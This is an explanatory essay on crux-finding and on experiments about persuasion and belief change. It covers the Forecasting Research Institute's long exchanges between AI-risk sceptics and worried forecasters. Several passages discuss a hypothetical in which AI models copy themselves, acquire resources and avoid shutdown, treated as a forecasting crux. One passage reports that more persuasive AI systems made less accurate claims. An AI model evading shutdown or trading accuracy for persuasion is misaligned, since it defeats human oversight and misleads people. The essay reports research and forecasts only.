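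Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance to AI learning to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. The value of information (VOI) from learning whether it happens is 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. That is about 2% of what she would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. They use logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

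For value of discrimination, they first measure the disagreement between credences a and b as D = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a). This simplifies to the difference between the credences multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. Then

VOD = D now − [w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if not C],

where w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. To find it, they multiply the two people's odds together, take the square root and convert the result back into a probability. A crux with a positive VOD is convergent, because the two people should disagree less once they know the answer. A crux with a negative VOD is divergent.

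A percentage fall in D does not mean an equal percentage fall in the gap between two forecasts. For one pair, Rosenberg and colleagues found that a crux would reduce D by 5.35%. They then reduced the pair's 22.7-point gap by the same percentage, to 21.48 points. Weighting the pair's own forecasts by w gives about 21.7 points. The error is small, and on either figure one of their best cruxes would hardly narrow the gap.

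### When settling a crux narrows the gap

Take two people, A and B, who disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. If the crux holds, A's credence will be a₁ and B's will be b₁. If it fails, they will be a₀ and b₀. Suppose both give the crux the same probability, p. By the averaging rule, A is now at p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀, and B is at p × b₁ + (1 − p) × b₀. Subtracting one from the other gives the present gap:

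p × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p) × (a₀ − b₀).

If p is right, this is also the average gap after they learn the answer, so settling the crux doesn't bring them closer on average. If one answer would narrow the gap, the other must widen it. This holds for the signed gap, which becomes negative if A and B swap places. If they might swap, the average size of the gap grows. Value of discrimination behaves similarly, and can never be positive when two people give the crux the same probability.

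A and B can therefore expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. Suppose A gives it 60% and B gives it 20%. The table shows their credences in catastrophe, along with the averages calculated by an onlooker who gives the crux 40%.

| | Now | Crux holds | Crux fails | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 35% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 4% | 0.25% | 1.75% |
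| Gap, in points | 24 | 31 | 9.75 | 18.25 |

The onlooker expects the gap to shrink by 5.75 points, to 18.25. A, who was too confident that the crux would hold, accounts for 5 of those points, and B accounts for the other 0.75. But 18.25 is an average, and the actual gap will be larger or smaller. If the crux holds, A and B will both be more worried and further apart than they are now.

How far the gap should be expected to narrow depends on whose probabilities are used. By A's it should fall only to 22.5 points, and by B's to 14. Each expects their own credence to stay the same on average and the other's to move towards it. If the right probability for the crux were above about 67%, the gap would be more likely to widen than to narrow, and would widen on average.

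On the institute's measures, the VOI is 0.019 for A and 0.0037 for B. B is already nearly certain and has less to learn, so B's smaller VOI is a larger share of its maximum (15%, compared with 8% for A). The VOD is 0.134, or 37% of their present disagreement, so this is a far stronger crux than any Rosenberg and colleagues found for their median pair.

If A and B had both given the crux 40%, with their conditional forecasts unchanged, they would start 18.25 points apart and, on average, stay that far apart after settling it. The crux would still be worth settling, because A's VOI would be about 9% of the maximum and both would expect their own forecasts to become more accurate.

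This supports the requirement that the two people disagree about a double crux. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* separates disagreement about how likely an event is from disagreement about how it would affect the outcome. Answering the crux removes only the first kind. A and B would still disagree about how dangerous the world is given that answer, and this second disagreement accounts for most of their gap.

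### Ten small cruxes

A numerical example can also illustrate Lewis's objection that serious opinions rest on many considerations. Suppose A and B agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, plus 4 percentage points for each of ten independent claims that is true. A thinks each claim is 80% likely to be true and B thinks each is 20% likely, so A's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 33% and B's is 9%, again 24 points apart.

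Settling one claim would narrow the gap to 21.6 points, whether the claim turned out true or false. If it were true, A would move up by 0.8 points and B by 3.2. They would have to settle five claims to halve the gap, and all ten to close it. A would probably not call any of the claims a crux, since the VOI of each is about 0.1% of the maximum.

The claims might also combine differently. If a catastrophe required all ten to be true, A would be at 11% and B would be close to zero. Proof that any one claim was false would then bring both to zero and end the dispute, but proof that one was true would raise A to 13% and widen the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants what they would think if several cruxes came out the same way, so nobody can simply add up the measured values.

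### Values and distant answers

Some cruxes can't be settled by experiment. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, but one would change career over a 1% chance and the other only over a 20% chance. They already agree on the facts, so the agreement theorem gives no reason to expect their decisions to converge. New evidence would bring them to the same decision only if it moved their shared credence below 1% or above 20%. Talking might still change how much one of them cares about future people, or show that what seemed to be a difference in values was a difference in expectations. But we can't use the averaging rule or the two measures to predict whether it will.

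Other cruxes will be resolved too late to be useful. In the institute's study, the most informative question for the worried group was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Neither formula accounts for when a question will be resolved, so a crux can score well even if nobody can use the answer for decades.

People can look for an earlier sign of what the answer will be, but a weak sign should narrow their disagreement much less than the answer would. Suppose A and B can't settle their crux until 2070, but a study in 2030 will indicate the right answer 70% of the time. If both accept that figure, the onlooker should expect the study to narrow their gap from 24 points to about 23.1, roughly a seventh of the narrowing expected from the answer itself.

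*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* lists very long-run questions among those on which forecasts can't converge, and recommends conditional forecasts to make people's vague models easier to read. A and B can still write down now what they would believe in 2070 under each answer. They would remain 24 points apart, but each would know which of the other's assumptions to question.

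## Controlled experiments on conversation and belief change

Testing whether looking for cruxes helps would require comparing it with ordinary conversation. *Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques*, a LessWrong post from before the 2020 US presidential election, proposes such a test for double crux.

### The proposed trial of double crux

Members of the public would sign up online and give credences on multiple-choice questions with definite answers, such as how many miles of road there are in Africa. The proposer would pair people who disagreed and randomly assign each pair to one of three groups. The first group would get no advice. The second would get general advice, such as treating the other person as a partner in solving a puzzle. The third would take an online course in double crux, ideally no longer than half an hour. Every pair would then talk for at least 30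 minutes, and both people would give their credences again, earning more money for more accurate answers. The proposer wanted at least 30 people in each group for a pilot.

The second group gets general advice, to control for the possibility that any coaching helps. If people taught double crux did better than those given no advice but no better than those given general advice, people could get the same benefit without the double crux course.

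The trial had two measures. One was how much evidence each person gained towards the right answer, in bits. A gain of one bit means that their odds on the right answer doubled. Someone who moves from 20% to 50% on the right answer has gone from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, a gain of 2 bits. Moving from 50% to 20% would be a loss of 2 bits.

The other measure was convergence. Ruth and Marek converged completely when they moved from 80% and 20% to 50% after their tests, but one gained 2 bits and the other lost 2, so on average they gained nothing.

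The pilot could have detected only a large benefit. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 2 bits, the double crux group would have had to beat the general-advice group by an average of 0.85 bits to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. That means multiplying the odds on the right answer by a further 1.8, which is a lot to expect from half an hour's training, though the proposer thought it was possible. The proposer also considered having skilled users of double crux rate the conversations. If the trial found no benefit, their ratings would help show whether the technique didn't work or the participants hadn't been taught it properly.

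The proposer doesn't seem to have published any results, and nobody else seems to have run a randomised trial of double crux with people.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to test a method that borrows from double crux. They took expert-level exam questions on which two models disagreed. In one condition, the models debated, and each had to defend its first answer. In the other, they looked for the crux of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answer. A weaker model then judged which answer was right, and did so correctly 62.1% of the time after the search for cruxes and 49.2% of the time after a debate. But only the models looking for cruxes could change their answers, so the improvement may have come from that freedom, with the cruxes adding little.

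### Conversations between people

Political campaigners have tested one kind of one-on-one conversation, deep canvassing, much more thoroughly. A canvasser asks a voter about their views without judging them, and the two exchange personal stories. *Durably reducing transphobia* (David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, 2016) studied 501 voters in Miami. Some talked with a canvasser about transgender people for about ten minutes, and the rest talked about recycling. The first group became less prejudiced, and the difference lasted at least three months.

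Kalla and Broockman ran three more experiments for *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), with 6,869 voters in all. In the first, canvassers who used only arguments had no effect on attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants. When canvassers also exchanged stories with voters, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That would move a typical voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

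This may be less discouraging than it seems for anyone who hopes to persuade a professor with arguments. Voters' feelings about a group of people are unlike a forecast of what a technology will do, and a story from someone's life is better evidence about the group than about the technology. The experiments also didn't test whether people's views became more accurate, because they measured attitudes that have no agreed right answer.

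Groups do better than individuals on some reasoning problems that have right answers. In *Collaborative reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a puzzle in which they see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people check the vowel but forget the card with the odd number, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on its back. Of the students working alone, 9% chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

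Once someone in the group explains why the odd number matters, the others can see that it does. A crux conversation should work well when one person has an argument that the other can check this way. For example, Shlegeris's listeners could see for themselves that the price of running a human-level AI matters, but they couldn't check this way whether such AI would arrive within 50 years.

### Conversations with AI systems

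In the largest recent experiments, a language model replaces one of the two people, so experimenters can hold thousands of conversations and change one feature at a time. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

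To find out why this works, the same team (Costello, Pennycook and Rand 2026, *Just the Facts*) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their reasons, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In an experiment with 903 people, average confidence fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, among those who discussed their theory with an AI. It fell 1.4 points among those who talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Of those who began on the "true" side of the scale, about 23% ended on the "false" side after discussing their theory, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

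In a separate experiment with 1,290 people, the team removed possible causes one by one.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Usual dialogue | 10.9 |
| The AI tries to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants think they are in a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| The AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

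Only removing the facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The experiment would probably have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so a friendly tone might still help a little. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that it made no significant difference whether participants thought they were talking to an AI tool or a human expert. A well-informed person might therefore do as well as the AI, but it is hard to be that well informed about whichever theory someone brings up.

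Deep canvassing seems to point the other way, since the stories had an effect there and the arguments had none. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared the two approaches on political questions, using AI systems and almost 77,000 British adults. Systems told to give facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points. Systems told only to be persuasive moved them by 8.3 points, and those told to use deep canvassing moved them by less. But a chatbot has no personal experiences to recount, so this may be weak evidence about human canvassers.

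Estimates of how much the back-and-forth of conversation adds to persuasion vary. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. Costello and colleagues found that a single message written for the individual kept about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. That would make the dialogue about 27% more effective, but their margin of error runs from no advantage to about 70%, so the two results are compatible. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials, with 811 and 838 Americans, in which chatbots were about as effective as static text, and as people with an incentive to persuade. A researcher who can't arrange a meeting might therefore get much of the benefit by writing a letter that answers the other person's particular reasons.

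The effects on political opinions partly lasted. A month later, Hackenburg and colleagues still detected between 36% and 42% of the original change, and Walter also found effects.

A lasting change in belief isn't necessarily an improvement. The conspiracy theories in these experiments were mostly false, so people who came to doubt them were usually moving towards the truth. We can't assume the same about political questions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about the merits of feminism. Some spoke to a version that argued for it and others to a version that argued against it. Both versions moved opinions in the direction they argued, though the first moved them further. Walter's first chatbot was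 meant to move people towards the middle of the scale on American support for Ukraine, so it would have counted as a success even if the best answer lay elsewhere on the scale.

### Experiments with arguments about AI risk

Nobody seems to have published a randomised study of one-on-one conversations about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's long exchanges between sceptics and worried forecasters had no control group. The chatbot described in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* argues that AI threatens human existence and asks users how much it changed their minds. Its makers acknowledge that the users who answer may not be typical. They also received favourable ratings from AI safety researchers, who presumably already agreed with the chatbot.

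*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments on reading about AI risk, with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group read none. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

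Full arguments may not change minds much more than headlines do. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a self-described "small and scrappy" poll, asked Americans to estimate the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, before and after reading one of eleven arguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

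One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising estimates. The real arguments therefore did have some advantage, but how compelling people found an argument was a poor guide to its effect. An organiser should probably not make much of a stranger saying "that's a good point".

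In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. People may have been responding reasonably to hearing both sides, or they may simply have followed whatever they read last. The least effective argument was the one from expert opinion, which mentioned that experts put the probability of extinction at around 5%. A commenter pointed out that this could lower the estimates of people who had started higher, and the average starting estimate was 24%. If people defer to experts, citing them can therefore lower estimates that the speaker meant to raise.

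People who know the subject may react differently from the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about why advanced AI might kill everyone. Of 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

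The survey had no control group, Soares was the speaker, and the audience had come by choice, with a median estimate of about 50% before the talk. Two experts out of ten are also too few to show that talks like this make experts less worried. But across the whole audience, estimates clearly rose less among people who had already heard more, as one would expect if they had already taken the arguments into account.

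### Whether people can name their own cruxes

Double crux also depends on people knowing what would change their minds. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings themselves, and almost all denied that position could have affected their choice.

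People can invent reasons for moral opinions as easily as for preferring one of four identical pairs of stockings. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people fill in a survey, then used a magician's trick to reverse some of the statements they had answered. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. If asked, they would presumably have named cruxes for the reversed opinions too.

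Neither experiment included a question about what would change the person's mind. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) put that question to language models in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times, using the same scouting reports each time. They then compared every pair of forecasts to find the factual questions on which the two differed and which might have changed the conclusion, and treated these as the model's real cruxes. Separately, they asked the model to predict the cruxes in advance.

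For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, and one real crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Reber and colleagues grouped equivalent questions and found that only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and real cruxes. When they randomly shuffled the labels "predicted" and "real", 39.2% did. For 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, 39.9% of the groups contained both, compared with 70.9% after shuffling.

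The shuffle gives the overlap to expect if both lists came from the same pool of questions, so a lower figure means that the lists were largely about different things, not that the model would have done better by guessing. The models were also small, and in the Metaculus tests the predictor wasn't given the web pages that the forecasts relied on. Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came much closer to the shuffle, with an overlap of 18.8% against 25.1%. If people are similar, Ruth would do better to write out her whole case for staying in interpretability before trying to name its cruxes.

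*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name good cruxes for questions about world events, such as whether the items stolen from the Louvre would be found by the end of the year. Eight models each proposed one crux for each of 293 open prediction-market questions. When a crux was settled, *CruxBench* measured how far the market's probability moved, using the same value-of-information measure as the Forecasting Research Institute, but in bits.

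The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a market moving from 50% to about 57%. A randomly chosen moment scored 0.007 bits (50% to 55%), and the biggest move, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.129 bits (50% to 71%). More capable models scored higher, so newer ones may well have improved on this.

Small differences in wording could determine whether a crux was useful. For the Louvre theft, one model's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market a good deal, so the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The second scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted. Ruth and Marek could make the same mistake by waiting for a formal report on an experiment whose result everyone in the building has already heard.

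Both studies tested models, so they can't show how well people do. The closest human evidence may be in the conspiracy experiments, where participants gave their reasons and the AI then argued against them. Their belief fell about as much when the statement they rated left out the evidence they had cited, so the arguments weakened the belief itself and not just a few details. But average confidence fell by less than a fifth, so either the AI failed to refute most people's reasons or many of those reasons weren't cruxes.

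### Researchers with settled views

The AI systems in these experiments had far more information about the subjects discussed than most participants did. A safety researcher has no such advantage over a machine-learning professor, who may know more about machine learning and may have heard the arguments for AI risk many times.

Costello and colleagues asked people whether they had heard counterarguments before. Those who had heard many changed their minds about as much as those who had heard few, which is encouraging. Those who thought the counterarguments they had heard were weak changed less, by 3.5 points for each standard deviation in how weak they thought them, though the evidence for this was thin. Many sceptical professors probably think the arguments they have heard for AI risk are weak. A professor who has dismissed the usual case would need to hear something new, or a better answer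 to the objection that led them to dismiss it.

Belief fell by 8 points even among people who said their conspiracy theory was very important to their view of the world. But few of them stood to lose a research programme by changing their minds. The AI could also use the record of past events to show that they were wrong, whereas much of the dispute about AI risk concerns events that haven't happened.

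Specific evidence against a person's own reasons probably also works better than friendliness alone in conversations with researchers. Being open about one's aims seems to weaken persuasion very little, since people who knew that the AI would try to persuade them shifted their views nearly as much as those who didn't. An organiser who hides the purpose of a meeting would therefore risk losing a good deal of trust for little benefit.

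None of these experiments tracked what participants later worked on. The 2024 conspiracy study came closest, finding changes in what people said they intended to do. An advising service with more applicants than places could choose among suitable applicants at random and compare what those it advised and those it turned away were working on a year later.

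## Long structured exchanges between people who disagree about AI risk

Most of the conversations in these experiments lasted minutes, but the Forecasting Research Institute has organised two exchanges that went on for months, giving people who disagreed about AI risk time to study each other's reasons. Many of the participants were superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions.

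### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The 172 questions included how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they looked at another team's forecasts and reasons.

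Participants can't wait until 2100 to be rewarded for accuracy, so besides rewarding accurate forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute tried giving bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts well (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 2023).

Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had "materially moved the other's views".

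Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

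We would also expect extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024 from someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in 2060. Overestimating how much other people worry is better evidence that someone has been talking mostly to people who agree with them. But it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI, and superforecasters can also look for confirmation of their own views.

Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Another, whose teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten their own reasoning. A third wondered whether belonging to a team had made people stubborn.

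The experts' 3% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, because the experts were an unusual group. A commenter noted that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and another quoted the institute's figure that about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup.

Others thought participants had never properly discussed the arguments. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the case that AI could cause extinction and couldn't absorb it while discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he wasn't ready to explain why he disagreed.

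### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with fewer people, a single subject and live conversation. They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

They chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. They also recruited 11 worried participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project, recommended many of this second group.

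The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. The sceptics had extra reading, including Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The project was therefore a better test of whether learning more changes sceptics' minds than of whether it changes worried people's minds.

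Every two weeks, each participant had a one-hour video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. These calls were much like the conversations Tyre facilitates, but each participant spent only about four hours on them over the whole project, the minimum Tyre would set aside for one serious dispute. Most of the discussion was in writing on a forum, so the project is weaker evidence about private conversation than its length suggests.

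Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A collapse counted only if it lasted at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The two groups' median estimates moved slightly closer together, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

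Many participants said events, rather than arguments, had changed their minds. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they now expected a better response from society. One of those three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Only one of the six cited a fact that could easily have come up in discussion, namely how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

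Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the five-point fall was due to the exchange. Eleven similar people who had only read the news might have become less worried too. The participants also held strong, well-defended views at opposite ends of the dispute, so a researcher who hasn't made up their mind might be easier to persuade.

Scientists in other fields don't often abandon their views in adversarial collaborations either. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% of the participants surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One participant objected that this was the wrong question, because science is about theory and evidence, not what scientists believed beforehand.

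### Had they misunderstood each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the disagreement lasted. One was that the two groups hadn't engaged with each other enough or didn't understand each other's arguments. To test it, they asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side.

The answers mostly matched. One worried participant, under the alias Yael, summarised a sceptical argument as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go wrong. Yael's argument for the worried side was "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", because many things would all have to go right. The sceptics correctly listed the speed of recent progress and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend as reasons for worry. One sceptic, Blake, played the worried side so fully as to complain about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

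This is good evidence that these sceptics had heard the case for AI risk, which was Alexander's main doubt about the tournament. But a person can list the arguments for a religion without grasping why anyone finds them convincing, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the worried group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 worried participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied.

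### Cruxes that events could settle by 2030

Another hypothesis was that the two groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, they should agree much more once they knew what had happened. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each.

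The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI models could cause a catastrophe. The median sceptic gave this conclusion a 1% chance and the median worried participant gave it 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every worried participant, and for 49 of the 121 pairs this question was expected to reduce their disagreement at least as much as any other.

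Even so, it would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair, Blake and Yael, who began 22.7 points apart.

| | Chance of a "yes" | Catastrophe if "yes" | Catastrophe if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (worried) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

If the answer is yes, Yael and Blake will be about 30 points apart, further than when they started. If it is no, they will be about 19 points apart, because Yael will be less worried and Blake's view will hardly have changed. The question was a good crux mainly because evaluators might find nothing, which would reassure the worried group.

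A no is the answer most likely to bring the two sides together, but it can't come until the end of 2030, which is still four years away in late 2026. A yes could come at any time before then, and worried people may relax gradually if the years pass without one.

People may disagree about whether a question has resolved yes. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong asked what would count as a model avoiding shutdown. The model might only need to rent space from several cloud companies and restart any copy that someone deleted, or it might have to break into secure computing centres, which the reader thought much harder.

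People may also disagree about what a yes means. Zoe, a worried participant, would find a yes somewhat reassuring because it would show that evaluators were doing their job. James, a sceptic, pointed out that models might have these abilities "only barely", and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Alex Lawsen suggested to Rosenberg and colleagues that people may picture different events for the same answer. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine a model resisting a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine one that only technically meets the definition.

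Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median member of each group said their estimate wouldn't change at all if American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required developers to test AI systems before deployment.

Rosenberg and colleagues separate cruxes from what they call red flags, events that would change someone's mind a lot but probably won't happen. For example, the median sceptic's estimate of AI risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but the median sceptic gave this only about a 0.2% chance. A sceptical professor who is asked "what would change your mind?" may honestly name a red flag, which is of little use to the person asking, so it helps to also ask how likely the event is.

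These conditional forecasts are rough. In a ten-minute forecast, the median worried participant put the chance of catastrophe at 37% if the two deadly events occurred. In the longer forecast on a version of the same question, the figure was 17%, which was lower than the forecast if the events didn't occur. Differences in wording, or in who answered, may explain some of this. Participants also didn't forecast the chance of catastrophe if the answer to a question was no, so Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it from the other forecasts.

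The best cruxes for individuals were more informative than the best cruxes for their groups. The best question for the sceptics as a group gave the median sceptic 1.15% of the information they would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. When Rosenberg and colleagues used each sceptic's own best question, the median was 9.53%. For the worried group, the figures were 2.43% and 5.29%. This gives some support to looking for cruxes one-on-one, because a question that matters to one sceptic may not matter to another. But each person's best question was the one that scored highest out of more than 30, and the scores were rough, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

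### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people they already agreed with would change their minds. For sceptics, the question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic would put the chance at 1%, and if not, at 0.02%.

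The worried group cared most about the views of five AI safety researchers: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. If at least three of them said their estimate of the risk had halved by 2030, the median worried participant would lower their own estimate to 6%. Of the nine sceptics who answered this question, seven wouldn't change their estimate at all. One of them, Gus, explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and that it would depend on why they had changed their minds.

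By the institute's measure, this question was also the most likely to drive the two groups apart. For a typical pair, Riley and Claire, it would widen a 30-point gap to about 33 points. But Riley, the worried one, saw a 20% chance of the researchers becoming less worried and expected no change in the gap on average. The measure shows a widening only because it puts that chance at about 5%, a compromise between Riley's 20% and Claire's 1%.

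The Forecasting Research Institute offers two explanations for these results. People may defer to those they are close to socially or intellectually, which psychologists call normative influence. Or they may reason that if people whose judgement they trust have changed their minds, something surprising must have come to light, which is informational influence. The institute thinks the second explanation is more likely but hasn't tested it.

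Gus's answer fits the informational reading, since he wanted to know the researchers' reasons. Nine of the 11 sceptics were themselves superforecasters from the tournament, so another possible explanation is that when they imagined that group becoming more worried, they were imagining a world in which they had seen the same alarming evidence. One way to separate the readings would be to tell people everything their peers had learned, and then see whether hearing the peers' conclusions changed their views any further.

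Both readings are discouraging for anyone who hopes to change a researcher's mind in a single private conversation. A sceptic who trusts other sceptics' judgement may give little weight to an hour with a safety researcher. If they do change their mind, the continued doubts of people they trust will count against the new view.

### Disagreements about the distant future

The third hypothesis was that the groups had different long-term expectations. The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The median worried participant gave 88%.

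They also gave similar chances that AI would eventually do something terrible, such as cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

| When it happens | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up.)

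The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never". The sceptics thought that some important tasks would need humans for a long time, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

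The similar totals at the bottom of the table don't imply similar research priorities, because a danger two centuries away gives a researcher less reason to change fields now. The groups also remained far apart on disasters that would leave survivors. The median worried participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

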